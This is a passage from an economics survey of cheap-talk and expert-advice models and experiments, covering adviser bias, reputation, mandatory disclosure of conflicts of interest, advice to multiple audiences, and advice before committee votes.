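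Credulity also changes the case for regulation. In the cheap-talk model, a bank bears part of the cost of its analysts' bias, so it has a reason to separate research from investment banking voluntarily. If the bank can profit from credulous investors, it may not separate them unless a regulator requires it. Kartik and colleagues note that requiring separation would protect credulous investors without hurting those who can already decode the reports.

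Henry Blodget, a Merrill Lynch analyst during the technology bubble, illustrates this concern. Wang, Spezio and Camerer (2009) recount in *Pinocchio's Pupil* that he never gave an internet stock either of the two worst ratings on a five-point scale between 1999 and 2001. He kept a favourable rating on LifeMinders as its shares fell from $22.69 to between $3 and $5, while disparaging the company in private emails. US authorities later banned him from the industry for life and fined him millions of dollars.

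### What senders and receivers did

Field data rarely show what an adviser knew or how far the adviser's interests differed from the listener's. Experimenters can set both in a laboratory. *An Experimental Study of Strategic Information Transmission* (Dickhaut, McCabe and Mukherji, 1995) reports an early direct test with four states and four actions. Listeners' actions matched the state less often as their preferences and the advisers' diverged.

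That design made it hard to tell equilibria apart. A receiver with no information should choose action 2 or 3 and has no reason to prefer either. A receiver who happens to choose 2 after hearing "2" and 3 after hearing "3" will look like someone who believes those messages.

Cai and Wang (2003), in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, designed a sharper test. Their subjects, mostly undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles, played in pairs, never with the same partner twice. The computer drew a state from 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 and showed it to the sender, who sent a number to the receiver. The receiver then chose an action from 1 to 9 and earned most by matching the state. The sender earned most if the action exceeded the state by 0.5, 1.2, 2 or 4, depending on the round. Both players knew this bias.

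If each state stands for a fifth of the budget range, the biases correspond to 0.05, 0.12, 0.2 and 0.4 in the running example. Full honesty is an equilibrium at the smallest bias, because the states are so far apart, but babbling is the only equilibrium at the largest. The table gives correlations, where 1 means two numbers move together perfectly and 0 means they have no linear relationship. Each cell shows the correlation in the most informative equilibrium, followed by the one Cai and Wang observed.

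| Sender's bias | State and message | Message and action | State and action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 / 0.92 | 1.00 / 0.97 | 1.00 / 0.88 |
| 1.2 | 0.75 / 0.90 | 0.87 / 0.92 | 0.87 / 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.50 / 0.73 | 0.71 / 0.79 | 0.71 / 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.00 / 0.39 | 0.00 / 0.54 | 0.00 / 0.21 |

All three observed correlations fall as the bias rises, as Crawford and Sobel's theory predicts. Blume, Lai and Lim (2017), in a survey also called *Strategic Information Transmission*, single out this prediction as especially interesting for experiments. They suspect that players will find it harder to settle on a particular equilibrium than if their interests coincided, because announcing an interval is not an obviously natural way to use messages.

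The second regularity is *overcommunication*, which means that senders convey more information than the most informative equilibrium allows. At every bias above 0.5, messages revealed more about the state, and receivers followed them more closely, than that equilibrium predicts. At a bias of 4, senders chose "9" in 332 of 580 cases, but the rarer messages were still informative. When a sender said "1", the state was 1 in 61 percent of cases.

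But the extra information did not always improve decisions. At biases of 1.2 and 2, actions tracked the state less closely than in equilibrium, although the gap is statistically significant only at 2. At a bias of 4, receivers earned an average of 65.8 points, less than the 71.6 they could have expected by ignoring every message and choosing 5. Senders earned 36.9 points, more than the predicted 29.5.

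The messages were useful to anyone who could interpret them. Cai and Wang calculate that in the session they used to study individual behaviour, also with a bias of 4, the best response to the senders' actual habits would have earned 76.6 points, while believing every message would have earned 58.2. In two further sessions with smaller penalties for errors, receivers at this bias earned about as much as they would have by ignoring the messages.

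Wang and colleagues found the same two regularities among students at the California Institute of Technology, using states from 1 to 5 and biases of 0, 1 and 2. At a bias of 2, where babbling is the only equilibrium, the correlations were still around 0.3. *Cheap Talk Games* (Hsieh and Wang, 2016) reports similar overcommunication among Taiwanese subjects.

### Why senders reveal too much

One explanation is that people dislike lying. *Preferences vs. Strategic Thinking* (Lafky, Lai and Lim, 2022) cites an experiment by Uri Gneezy in which subjects gave up money to avoid lying, even when they would have accepted the same choice without a lie. Kartik's model includes this kind of lying cost. However, its receivers interpret messages correctly, so it can't explain why Cai and Wang's receivers did worse than if they had ignored the messages. Some of them must have misread the senders or made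 mistakes.

Another explanation is that people reason only a few steps ahead. In a *level-k* model, players assume that others think one step less than they do. At the lowest level, senders tell the truth and receivers believe them. At the next level, senders add their bias to the state and receivers subtract it. At the level after that, with a bias of 4, senders always say "9" and receivers always choose 5. These steps resemble the rounds of exaggeration and discounting in the budget example, except that different people stop at different rounds.

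Cai and Wang looked for these types among 32 subjects who played 31 rounds at a bias of 4. As senders, two were truthful, eight added their bias and ten nearly always said "9". Four did roughly what was best given how receivers actually behaved, and eight fitted no type. This explains overcommunication, because truthful senders and those who add their bias both reveal something about the state.

The fit is less conclusive than it looks. To reproduce the observed correlations, Cai and Wang had to assume that the unclassified subjects behaved randomly half the time and were truthful or trusting the other half. A rival model, in which players hold correct beliefs but make mistakes, and make costlier mistakes less often, also came close to matching most of the correlations.

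Wang and colleagues obtained more direct evidence of how senders reason by tracking their eyes as they looked at a table of payoffs. Senders spent about five times as long on the row for the true state as on each of the other rows, although a receiver would not know which row applied. This suggests that they had trouble seeing the problem from the receiver's side. Senders whom the researchers classified as higher-level thinkers also tended to look at the payoffs they needed for their extra steps of reasoning.

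Senders' pupils widened more when they told bigger lies, which could reflect either guilt or mental effort. If guilt were restraining them, senders who paid more attention to receivers' payoffs should have lied less. But at a bias of 2, those who looked relatively often at these payoffs exaggerated more, with an average lie of 0.88 against 0.71 for the rest.

Lafky and colleagues tested the explanations against each other. A sender learned whether a colour was blue or green and advised a receiver, who could act on the advice or take a safe option. In theory the receiver should always choose the safe option. Two subjects shared each role and exchanged opinions on how to play, so the researchers could see what the subjects expected of their opponents. Subjects also completed a separate task in which they had no opponent and could lie to the experimenter.

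Most senders chose what was best for themselves given their beliefs, but few of those beliefs matched equilibrium. Honesty in the separate task poorly predicted honesty with an opponent. Subjects knew which rounds would determine their opponent's pay, but this had no detectable effect on what they said. These results suggest that mistaken beliefs explain senders' behaviour better than a taste for honesty or concern for others. However, the sender benefits from being believed whenever the colour is blue, so much of the truth-telling in this game would look self-interested anyway.

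Simple deference to experts seems less important. When Cai and Wang gave senders a signal that was only 90 percent reliable, and told receivers so, overcommunication hardly changed.

### Students and professional advisers

Most of these subjects were students playing for modest sums. Average earnings in Cai and Wang's sessions ranged from about $10 to $32, plus a $5 show-up fee. Professional advisers have more at stake and more practice, so the amount of extra honesty seen in the laboratory may be a poor guide to how honest their advice is.

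The evidence is mixed on whether subjects' behavior changes with practice. Cai and Wang found no clear trend over 31 rounds. They contrast this with an earlier experiment by Andreas Blume and coauthors, in which senders became less revealing and receivers less gullible over 60 rounds. Subjects in that experiment met the same opponents repeatedly and saw how other pairs had played. Exaggeration also grew over time in *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming* (Minozzi and Woon, 2016), where two senders with private biases advised one receiver.

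Professional advisers can also have more to lose by lying than students in an anonymous game, if they expect an audit, a fine or a damaged reputation. Wang and colleagues add that their abstract instructions, which never mentioned deception, may have made subjects feel less guilty about lying.

Evidence from financial markets supports the direction of these effects better than their size. Kartik and colleagues cite studies in which analysts with conflicts of interest gave overoptimistic recommendations and investors differed systematically in how they responded. So professionals do exaggerate, and some people who risk their own money appear to believe them. A committee can more safely expect less information from a more biased adviser than rely on the extra candour that students show.

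## Advice from an expert whose bias is unknown

A committee may not know how biased its expert is, or in which direction. Investors may not know that an analyst's employer is seeking business from the company under review, or patients that a drug company pays their doctor. The committee then has to judge both the facts and the expert's bias from the same report.

### How possible bias weakens honest advice

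*Political Correctness* (Morris 2001) uses a simpler state than the running example. The right budget is either 0 or 1, with equal probability. Suppose the expert has a signal of the right budget that is correct 75 percent of the time. Suppose also that there is an 80 percent chance the expert is aligned, meaning the expert wants exactly what the committee wants. Otherwise the expert is biased and wants the highest possible budget whatever the facts.

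Under squared-error loss, the committee sets the budget equal to the probability that the right figure is 1. If it were sure the expert was aligned, it would set 0.75 after a report of 1 and 0.25 after a report of 0. But a biased expert always reports 1. Out of 100 cases, 60 produce a report of 1, 40 from aligned experts and 20 from biased ones. The report is correct in 30 of the aligned cases and 10 of the biased ones, so after a report of 1 the committee sets the budget at 40/60, or 0.67.

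An aligned expert with a signal of 1 therefore tells the truth and gets 0.67, although both sides would want 0.75 if they shared what they know. The committee's average loss is 0.2083. It would be 0.1875 with an expert known to be aligned and 0.25 with no advice, so a one-in-five chance of bias removes a third of the benefit of advice. Aligned experts can't solve this by announcing that they are aligned, because biased experts would announce the same thing.

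### Telling the truth until it matters

An expert who advises repeatedly can build a record. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) studies a listener who is unsure of an adviser's motives and can judge them only by what the adviser does. The adviser benefits from becoming credible by giving accurate information, and in some situations then benefits from using that credibility to mislead the listener.

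In this model the adviser is either a friend, who tells the truth, or an enemy, who gains whatever the committee loses and so wants the decision to be as wrong as possible. The committee thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the adviser is a friend. One version has two rounds, and the second decision matters five times as much as the first. In each round the right budget is 0 or 1, the adviser knows which, and everyone learns the truth after the decision.

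In the second round the enemy lies, because it no longer needs to be trusted. A committee that is still 80 percent confident sets 0.8 after a report of 1, when the right figure is 0. It loses 0.64, or 3.2 after multiplying by five. If the enemy had lied in the first round, the committee would know it and ignore the second report. It would set 0.5 and lose 0.25, or 1.25 after multiplying by five. Being trusted in the second round is therefore worth 1.95 to the enemy.

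Now suppose the committee expects everyone to tell the truth in the first round and acts on whatever it hears. A lie would gain the enemy 1, which is less than 1.95, so the enemy tells the truth, as the committee expected. But the committee learns nothing about the adviser, because a friend and an enemy would have sent the same report. Its confidence stays at 80 percent.

The enemy always tells the truth in the first round only if the second decision matters at least 2.6 times as much as the first. If the two matter equally, the enemy lies in the first round about 83 percent of the time, and a true report raises the committee's confidence in the adviser to about 96 percent. A good record is evidence of good motives only if an adviser with bad motives would have been tempted to lie at the time.

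### Distorting advice to look unbiased

In Sobel's model, a friend always tells the truth. Morris found that a friend who cares about being believed later may not tell the truth.

Suppose the expert with a 75 percent signal, who is either aligned or always wants more, now advises twice. The truth again becomes public after each decision. In the second round the expert has no reputation to protect, so the aligned type is honest and the biased type reports 1. Both types do better if the committee trusts them, because it then responds more to a report of 1.

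In the first round, the biased expert must say 1 more often than the aligned expert does. Otherwise saying 1 would not damage the expert's reputation, and a biased expert would have no reason to say anything else. A report of 1 is therefore a sign of bias even when it is correct. Suppose the biased expert cares equally about the two decisions, and so always says 1. If the aligned expert is honest, a correct report of 1 lowers the committee's confidence that the expert is aligned from 80 to 75 percent, and an incorrect one lowers it to 50 percent. A report of 0 raises it to 100 percent, whether or not the report is correct.

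An aligned expert whose signal is 1 must then choose between a better decision now and more influence later. With these numbers, the expert will not always report honestly if the committee and the aligned expert care more than about 34 times as much about the second decision as about the first. This threshold falls to about 12 if the committee starts out 50 percent confident, and to about 7 if it starts out 20 percent confident. These are large multiples, but the second decision can stand for all the advice the expert hopes to give in future. Morris adds that experts may protect their reputations to win promotion or be hired again.

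Once aligned experts start saying 0 against their own signals, the committee gives a report of 0 less weight. A false 0 then does less damage to the current decision, which makes it more tempting. Morris proves that if the future matters enough, the committee learns nothing in the first round about the facts or the expert, even when the expert is aligned and wants only to help it. One of his examples is a Cold War foreign policy analyst who favoured better relations with Cuba but did not want to seem soft on communism.

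The argument holds only if the committee suspects a bias in a known direction. If the bad adviser is Sobel's enemy, who wants the wrong decision in either state, neither report looks suspicious in itself and a friend can safely be honest. The expert's information must also be imperfect and impossible to prove. If experts always knew the truth, the committee could treat any false report as proof of bias, and even biased experts would be honest if they cared enough about the future. In the model, the committee also can't pay for accuracy or commit in advance to how it will respond.

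Reputation can also help the committee. A biased expert may give more honest advice to seem aligned, and the committee may learn whom to trust. If the first decision matters more to the committee than the second, there is an equilibrium in which the committee gets both benefits and aligned experts stay honest.

People do distort advice this way in laboratory experiments, though for a more immediate reason. In *Biased Recommendations from Biased and Unbiased Experts*, Chung and Harbaugh (2017) had an expert recommend one of two actions to a decision-maker, who could also reject both. When decision-makers were unsure whether the expert was biased, biased experts lied more. Unbiased experts tended to push the action that a biased expert would not favour, because that made them more persuasive.

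### When disclosing the bias makes both sides worse off

Li and Madarász (2008), in *When mandatory disclosure hurts*, found that in many cases both the expert and the decision-maker do better if the expert's bias stays hidden than if the expert has to disclose it.

The original budget problem shows how this can happen. The right figure is again anywhere between 0 and 1, and the expert knows it exactly, but the expert is now equally likely to want 0.1 more or 0.1 less than that figure. If the expert has to disclose which, the committee again learns only which of two intervals contains the right figure. The committee's average loss is then 0.0308, and the expert's is 0.0408.

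If the bias stays hidden, there is an equilibrium in which the expert asks for the budget he or she wants and the committee grants it. When the expert asks for 0.50, the committee knows that the right figure is 0.40 if the expert wants more and 0.60 if the expert wants less. These are equally likely, so 0.50 is the committee's best choice. The expert gets the budget he or she wants and has no reason to exaggerate. The exception is at the ends of the range, because requests stop at 0.1 and 0.9. For example, an expert who wants more asks for 0.9 whenever the right figure is 0.8 or higher.

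The committee's average loss is now 0.0087 and the expert's is 0.0027. Disclosing the bias makes both worse off because the committee then knows which way to discount the advice, and the expert wants to exaggerate to make up for the discount. When the bias is hidden, the two possible biases cancel out on average, so the committee doesn't discount at all.

In this example, an expert whose bias is hidden can say something useful as long as that bias is below 0.5, while an expert whose bias is disclosed can do so only if it is below 0.25. Li and Madarász also identify settings in which mandatory disclosure prevents communication.

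*Mandatory disclosure of conflicts of interest* (Li and Liu, 2022) summarises the conditions for the strongest version of the result: the direction of the bias must be unknown, its size must not be too large, and the state and losses must be as in the budget problem. The exact cancelling in the example also requires the two directions to be equally likely. If the committee thought an upward bias more likely, it would have to discount again. Disclosure can also hurt communication when only the size of the bias is uncertain, as in two earlier papers cited in *Clearly Biased Experts* (Chakraborty and Harbaugh, 2008).

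### When disclosure helps

Disclosure does help in the first example of this section, where the biased expert always wants the highest budget. If experts had to disclose their bias, the committee would fully believe the aligned ones and ignore the biased ones, and its average loss would fall from 0.2083 to 0.2. The biased experts in this example never report anything useful, so hiding their bias only weakens the advice of the aligned experts.

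Li and Liu consider another case, in which experts can withhold evidence but can't lie. Suppose the expert holds a certificate stating the right figure and again wants either 0.1 more or 0.1 less than that. If the bias is hidden, the committee chooses 0.5 when the expert stays silent. Experts who want more stay silent when the figure is between 0.3 and 0.5, and those who want less stay silent when it is between 0.5 and 0.7. The committee's average loss is 0.0027. If the expert must disclose the bias, silence can no longer hide the figure, so the committee always learns it, as in the earlier certificate example.

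But disclosing the expert's bias can increase the average loss if the expert might have no certificate. An expert may then be silent because they have nothing to show, and a committee that knows the bias infers too much from the silence. Suppose the expert has a certificate 90 percent of the time. When an expert with a known upward bias stays silent, the committee sets 0.32, which is a poor choice if the expert knows nothing. Disclosing the bias raises the average loss from 0.0107 to 0.0140. With a bias of 0.1, disclosure reduces the loss only if the expert has a certificate more than about 98.6 percent of the time.

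Knowing the bias can also help when the expert advises on several issues. For example, the news network's reports on two scandals were credible only if viewers knew its priorities.

### What happened when advisers disclosed

These models assume that listeners draw the right conclusions from a disclosure. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested this assumption in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, and Cain's dissertation of the same title gives the details. The researchers asked 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University to act as estimators or advisers. Estimators guessed the value of six jars of coins, which they saw for about ten seconds from three feet away, and earned more for accurate guesses. Advisers could examine the jars closely. Some earned more if the estimator was accurate, while others earned more if the estimator guessed too high. Some of this second group had their incentive disclosed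 in large type beneath their advice.

The jars were worth $18.16 on average.

| Advisers' incentive | Average advice | Average estimate | Average size of error | Estimators' earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, disclosed | $16.48 | $14.21 | $5.25 | $1.64 |
| High estimates, hidden | $20.16 | $16.81 | $5.14 | $1.59 |
| High estimates, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 | $6.69 | $1.25 |

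Disclosure raised the advice by $4, but the average gap between advice and estimate grew by only about $2.50. Estimators made larger errors, and their earnings fell, though the drop was just short of statistical significance. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers exaggerated to offset the discount they expected, and that they felt freer to mislead people who had been warned. In the lying-cost model, this second effect is a lower cost of lying. A fully rational listener could still decode most of the resulting reports, but these estimators did not.

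The jars were a flawed test because people tended to undervalue them. Even advisers with an incentive for accuracy privately valued them at only $15.62 on average, so inflated advice sometimes brought estimators closer to the truth. Cain therefore describes a second experiment, in which 261 people estimated or advised on the sale prices of four Pittsburgh houses. Each estimator kept the same adviser for four rounds, and advisers wrote out their disclosures by hand. Advisers who gained from high estimates suggested an average of $236,137 when this incentive was hidden and $255,394 when they disclosed it. Estimators discounted the disclosed advice significantly this time, but the effects on earnings were similar to those in the first experiment.

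The harm to listeners is less certain than the exaggeration by advisers. In 2019 Sunita Sah repeated the research reported in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) and, like the original researchers, found little or no evidence that disclosure made listeners' estimates higher or less accurate, or made listeners discount the advice more. Other experiments have found that disclosure helps. Cain and Banker (2020) argue in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that these experiments often make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose.

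Listeners may also follow advice they don't trust. *The burden of disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) found in six experiments that disclosing an adviser's interest could reduce trust in the advice while increasing the pressure to follow it, because people felt obliged to satisfy that interest.

Disclosure looks more useful when advisers can choose whether to have a conflict. Sah and Loewenstein (2013), in *Nothing to Declare*, found that advisers with this choice avoided conflicts when they had to disclose them. Doctors, for example, can refuse gifts from drug companies, but the field evidence on doctors reviewed in *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021) is mixed. A Massachusetts disclosure law reduced prescriptions of both branded and generic versions of several kinds of drugs, so it isn't clear that patients got better advice. The 2012 federal law hardly changed average payments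 from drug companies, but the companies paid more money to fewer doctors.

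## One expert speaking to several listeners

An expert often addresses several people who each make their own decision. A firm's profit forecast, for example, reaches both the agency that rates its bonds and the union that negotiates wages. The firm wants the agency to think profits are high and the union to think they are low. Neither would believe the firm in a private meeting, but both may believe a public announcement.

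*Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) works out when this happens. The model has two possible states and two listeners. Each listener chooses between two actions, one suited to each state, and her payoff depends only on the state and her own choice. The expert receives a payoff from each listener's choice and cares about the total.

### Two states and two listeners

Suppose the firm's profits are either high or low. The table gives illustrative numbers for what the firm gains if a listener believes the truth instead of the opposite.

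| Profits | Gain from the rating agency | Gain from the union | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | +2 | −1 | +1 |
| Low | −1 | +2 | +1 |

In a private meeting with the agency, a firm with low profits loses 1 by admitting it, so it claims high profits, as a firm with high profits would, and the agency learns nothing. The union doesn't learn anything either, because the firm always tells it that profits are low.

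In public, the firm has to tell both listeners the same thing. If profits are high, a false claim that they are low would save 1 on wages but lose 2 on the rating. If profits are low, a false claim that they are high would gain 1 on the rating but lose 2 on wages. The firm therefore tells the truth in both cases. Farrell and Gibbons call this *mutual discipline*.

Even when the firm wants to mislead the two listeners in opposite directions, its announcement can inform them only if the stakes depend on the state. If a good rating were always worth 2 and low wage demands always worth 1, the firm would announce high profits whatever the truth, and the listeners would learn nothing.

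Adding a second listener can also make an expert who would be honest in private impossible to trust, which Farrell and Gibbons call *subversion*. Suppose a firm wants investors to supply as much capital as its prospects justify, so it gains 1 by telling them the truth, whether profits are high or low. A rival is also listening and will enter the market if it thinks profits are high. Keeping the rival out is worth 2 to the firm. When profits are high, admitting it publicly would gain the firm 1 from investors but lose it 2 by letting the rival in, so the firm would claim that profits are low. Investors therefore can't trust what the firm says publicly, even though they could have trusted it in private. Letters of recommendation may work the same way, since a writer may be less honest if the candidate will read the letter.

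If investors mattered more, with the truth worth 3 to the firm instead of 1, the firm could still be honest in public, and the rival would learn the truth as well. This case is called *one-sided discipline*. In one of the two remaining cases, the expert can be honest with each listener in private and therefore also in public, because an expert who gains from honesty with each listener separately also gains from honesty with both together. In the other case, honesty is impossible both in private and in public.

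Listeners in this model always prefer to know the truth, but the expert may prefer to keep quiet even when a public statement would be credible. Farrell and Gibbons describe a boss who knows which of two employees will get a promotion. Each employee will stay if the odds look even and leave if she learns that she has lost. Neither can believe a private assurance, since the boss would give the same one to both. A public announcement could be credible if losing the future appointee would be worse than losing the other employee. But the announcement would drive the other employee away, while silence keeps both, so the boss may say nothing in public.

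Such cases arise only when the two listeners, if uninformed, would act as if different states were true. In this example, each employee stays, as she would if she knew she was the one to be promoted. If uninformed listeners would both act as if the same state were true, and public honesty is credible, the expert also does at least as well by being honest as by babbling. The honest equilibrium then generally passes Farrell's test of self-confirming statements, and babbling fails it.

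### Opposite biases that cancel

With only two states, the expert reveals everything or nothing, unless the expert or a listener randomizes. *How to talk to multiple audiences* (Goltsman and Pavlov, 2011) extends the comparison to a state that can take any value between 0 and 1, where the expert can be partly honest.

Suppose a city and a county each set their own budget for flood defences, and the same figure is right for both. The expert wants the city to spend 0.1 more than that figure and the county to spend 0.1 less. If the expert speaks to each in private, neither conversation affects the other. The city again learns only whether the figure is below or above 0.3. The county learns only whether it is below or above 0.7, because the expert is tempted to understate the figure to the county. Each has an average loss of 0.0308.

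Now suppose the expert must speak in public and both listeners believe the report. If the expert overstates the figure by d, both budgets are d too high. The city's budget is then d − 0.1 away from what the expert wants, and the county's is d + 0.1 away. The expert's total loss is

(d − 0.1)² + (d + 0.1)² = 2d² + 0.02,

which is smallest when d is 0. The expert tells the exact truth, and both listeners' losses fall to zero. A small exaggeration would bring the city's budget closer to what the expert wants and push the county's further away. Because squared errors make the larger miss hurt more, the expert has nothing to gain. These losses thus make the stakes vary in the way that mutual discipline requires.

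For any two biases b₁ and b₂, the expert's total loss from an overstatement of d is

2(d − (b₁ + b₂)/2)² + (b₁ − b₂)²/2.

The second term doesn't depend on what the expert says, so in public the expert behaves as if speaking to one listener whose bias is the average of the two listeners' biases. The same rule applies when the expert faces a single listener and doesn't know which of two equally likely preferences that listener has.

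The cancellation depends on how much the expert cares about each listener. If the city's budget matters three times as much to the expert as the county's, the weighted average bias is 0.05 and exact honesty is no longer possible. The best public report then uses three intervals and leaves each listener with a loss of 0.0159, still about half the loss from private talk. Goltsman and Pavlov note that the simple weighted average works for squared errors but not for other loss functions, unless the weights are equal.

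### Public, private or both

The expert could also make a public statement and then add something in private. This *combined* communication can never be worse than the better of the two pure methods, because the expert can always babble in one channel. With biases of +0.1 and −0.1, it is no better than public talk. The expert's average loss from each budget is the listener's loss plus 0.01, so the expert's total loss is at least 0.02 under any procedure that leaves the decisions to the listeners, and honest public talk already achieves this minimum.

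The table shows the sum of the two listeners' average losses, assuming the most informative equilibrium for public and for private talk. Ranking the methods by this sum gives the same order as the expert's own ranking. Other pairs of biases give different rankings.

| Biases toward city and county | Private | Public | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.1 and −0.1 | 0.0617 | 0 | 0 |
| +0.5 and −0.5 | 0.1667 | 0 | 0 |
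| 0 and +0.1 | 0.0308 | 0.0319 | at most 0.0308 |
| 0 and +0.25 | 0.0833 | 0.0729 | at most 0.0670 |
| 0 and +0.5 | 0.0833 | 0.1667 | at most 0.0833 |

Public talk is best when the listeners disagree strongly but the expert's average bias is small. If the average bias is large, private talk is at least as good, because the expert may still be able to inform one listener. The last row is a case of subversion, because the city could learn everything in private, but in public the average bias is 0.25 and nobody learns anything.

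When the biases are 0 for the city and +0.1 for the county, private and public talk give almost the same total loss, but the listeners would prefer different methods. Moving from private to public talk raises the city's loss from 0 to 0.0159 and cuts the county's from 0.0308 to 0.0159. When the listeners make separate decisions, either method can be better for the expert too. By contrast, *Going Public* (Du, Li and Xu, 2026) finds that public messages are never worse for a leader who needs votes to pass a proposal.

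Combined talk beats both pure methods when the biases are 0 and +0.25. The expert announces publicly whether the figure is below or above 0.268. If it is below, the expert also tells the city the exact figure in private. If it is above, the expert says nothing more. The expert wants the county to spend more, and so is tempted to announce "above". But doing so would also leave the city with only a vague report, and the expert wants the city's budget to be exactly right.

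With private messages alone, the expert would tell the city the truth and still exaggerate to the county. The public statement rules out that combination. But the arrangement works only if the expert and the city stop talking after "above", even though they have no conflict and would both gain from continuing. If the city expected to hear the exact figure anyway, the expert would lose nothing by exaggerating, and the county would stop believing the public statement. Goltsman and Pavlov acknowledge that such an equilibrium may seem unnatural.

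They suggest it is more plausible when a firm can meet its lender in private but can't meet its many shareholders that way. The firm schedules a meeting only when business is very good or very bad, and tells the lender which. Shareholders see that a meeting is taking place but don't learn what the firm says there. In the budget problem with a bias of +0.25 toward both listeners, neither public nor private talk conveys anything, but an arrangement of this kind cuts the listeners' total loss from 0.1667 to about 0.141. The expert meets with the city if the figure is below 0.068 or above 0.979. If an expert with a middling figure called a meeting and told the city that the figure was very high, the county would take the meeting as a sign that the figure was probably low and would set a budget of only 0.26.

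### How subjects reacted to a second listener

*Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences* (Battaglini and Makarov, 2010) tested Farrell and Gibbons's predictions on 48 Princeton students. A computer tossed a coin and showed the result to a sender, who reported "heads" or "tails". Each listener then chose one of two actions and was paid for choosing the one that matched the coin. Subjects played 18 rounds in pairs, then 20 rounds in groups of three, where both listeners received the same message. Roles and groups changed at random every round. Subjects earned between $24.80 and $33.20, including $10 for showing up.

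Each three-person game combined two of the games that subjects had already played in pairs. In the mutual-discipline game, the truth gained the sender 20 points with one listener and lost 10 with the other, and the coin determined which. These are ten times the firm's payoffs in the first table. In the subversion game, the sender earned 10 points if the first listener chose correctly and 15 if the second chose wrongly.

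The table shows, in percent, how often senders told the truth and how often listeners acted on the message. Where a cell has two numbers, they refer to the first and second listener. For public messages, theory predicts 100 percent in the top three rows and 50 percent, no better than noise, in the bottom two.

| Game | Truth told to each alone | Truth told in public | Each believed when alone | Each believed in public |
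|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full communication | 97, 96 | 100 | 97, 97 | 98, 97 |
| One-sided discipline | 96, 72 | 92 | 97, 56 | 97, 17 |
| Mutual discipline | 43, 63 | 94 | 81, 85 | 95, 92 |
| Subversion | 97, 72 | 80 | 97, 56 | 22, 69 |
| No communication | 72, 63 | 56 | 56, 57 | 55, 70 |

The theory's clearest success is mutual discipline. Senders told the truth about half the time when speaking to either listener alone, but 94 percent of the time when speaking in public. Battaglini and Makarov made ten comparisons between a two-person game and the three-person game that contained it. Senders changed their behaviour as predicted in all ten, and listeners did so in eight.

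Subversion was weaker among senders than predicted. Adding a listener whom the sender wanted to mislead cut truth-telling from 97 to 80 percent, rather than to the predicted 50 percent. Given how often listeners believed the message, senders earned about 7 points on average by telling the truth and would have earned about 18 by lying. Senders seem to have focused more on the first listener, with whom they had no conflict.

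Listeners made the larger mistakes. In the one-sided-discipline game, the sender had more interest in informing the first listener than in misleading the second, so the second listener should have believed the message. The message was true 92 percent of the time, but the second listener believed it only 17 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent in the same conflict without another listener. Battaglini and Makarov suggest that these subjects considered their own conflict with the sender and ignored the other listener. The first listener in the subversion game also overreacted, acting against a message that was true 80 percent of the time.

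In mutual discipline, by contrast, listeners already believed more than 80 percent of messages when alone with the sender, even though those messages carried little information. A public announcement could therefore hardly raise their trust. The conflict in these pair games appeared in only one of the two states, which may have made it harder to notice.

Mistakes declined over the 20 three-person rounds, fastest where they were most common. The second listener's measured error fell by nearly two percentage points a round when that listener's own conflict of interest was a misleading guide to the whole game. In the published version, *Cheap talk with multiple audiences* (2014), Battaglini and Makarov also report signs that some people are systematically truthful as senders and trusting as listeners.

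All subjects played in pairs first, so comparing private with public talk also compares earlier with later rounds. This probably matters little for the senders' large shift in mutual discipline, since behaviour in pairs showed no significant trend. But the size of the effect may not carry over to other settings. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Drugov, Hernán-González and colleagues, 2013), a separate experiment, also found that speaking in public disciplined senders, but much less than the theory predicts. Its subjects reasoned fewer steps ahead when they addressed two listeners publicly, and more steps ahead when they addressed two privately instead of one.

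## Advice before a vote

In Farrell and Gibbons's model, each listener makes a separate choice, so bad advice to one doesn't hurt the other. When listeners vote, a single decision binds them all, so advice may hurt a member even if it changes only other members' votes.

### When the expert has to convince only the median

Suppose three members set the budget by vote. One wants exactly the right figure, one wants 0.2 less and one wants 0.1 more. The member who wants the right figure is the median in every state, so her favourite budget wins. The expert wants 0.1 more than she does, so the committee again learns only whether the figure is below or above 0.3. The expert wants the same budget as the third member, but that member can't decide the vote alone, so their agreement doesn't make public advice any more precise.

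*Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) uses the same shortcut for an expert who can withhold evidence but can't fake it. If preferences are single-peaked and the same voter is the median in every state, the expert only has to persuade that voter.

All three members benefit from the advice in the budget example. The median's average loss falls by 0.0525, as a single decision-maker's would. Each other member's average loss equals the median's plus the square of the distance between that member's favourite and hers. Advice doesn't change that distance, so the other members' average losses fall by the same amount.

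Advice benefits members less evenly when they take a yes-or-no vote. Suppose a project's quality is uniform on 0 to 1 and the three members have standards of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. If the project goes ahead, each member gains its quality minus their own standard, which can be negative. Without advice, they expect a quality of 0.5 and reject the project two to one. An expert with a standard of 0.3 recommends the project whenever its quality is above 0.3. Recommended projects have an average quality of 0.65, so they pass two to one. On average, the first two members gain 0.175 and 0.035 from the advice, and the strictest member loses 0.105.

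Such advice can't make the median member worse off, because her vote decides the outcome and she could always vote as she would have without it. When the advice turns a rejection into an approval, members with lower standards gain more than she does, so a majority benefits. *Optimal size of majoritarian committees under persuasion* reaches the same conclusion for a committee of one, where a persuasive expert never lowers the quality of the decision.

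### When the truth hurts everyone

The protection disappears if different members are decisive in different states. For example, a three-member committee might vote on a project with three equally likely states. In each state, the project gives two members +1 and the third −3.

| State | Member A | Member B | Member C | Vote once the state is known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +1 | −3 | Yes, 2 to 1 |
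| 2 | +1 | −3 | +1 | Yes, 2 to 1 |
| 3 | −3 | +1 | +1 | Yes, 2 to 1 |
| Average | −1/3 | −1/3 | −1/3 | |

Without advice, every member expects −1/3 from the project and votes no, so everyone gets 0. Suppose an expert who always wants approval truthfully announces the state. In every state, two members learn that they will gain and vote yes, so the project always passes and each member gets −1/3 on average. Although the expert is truthful and all three members vote in their own interest, each member would do better on average without the advice.

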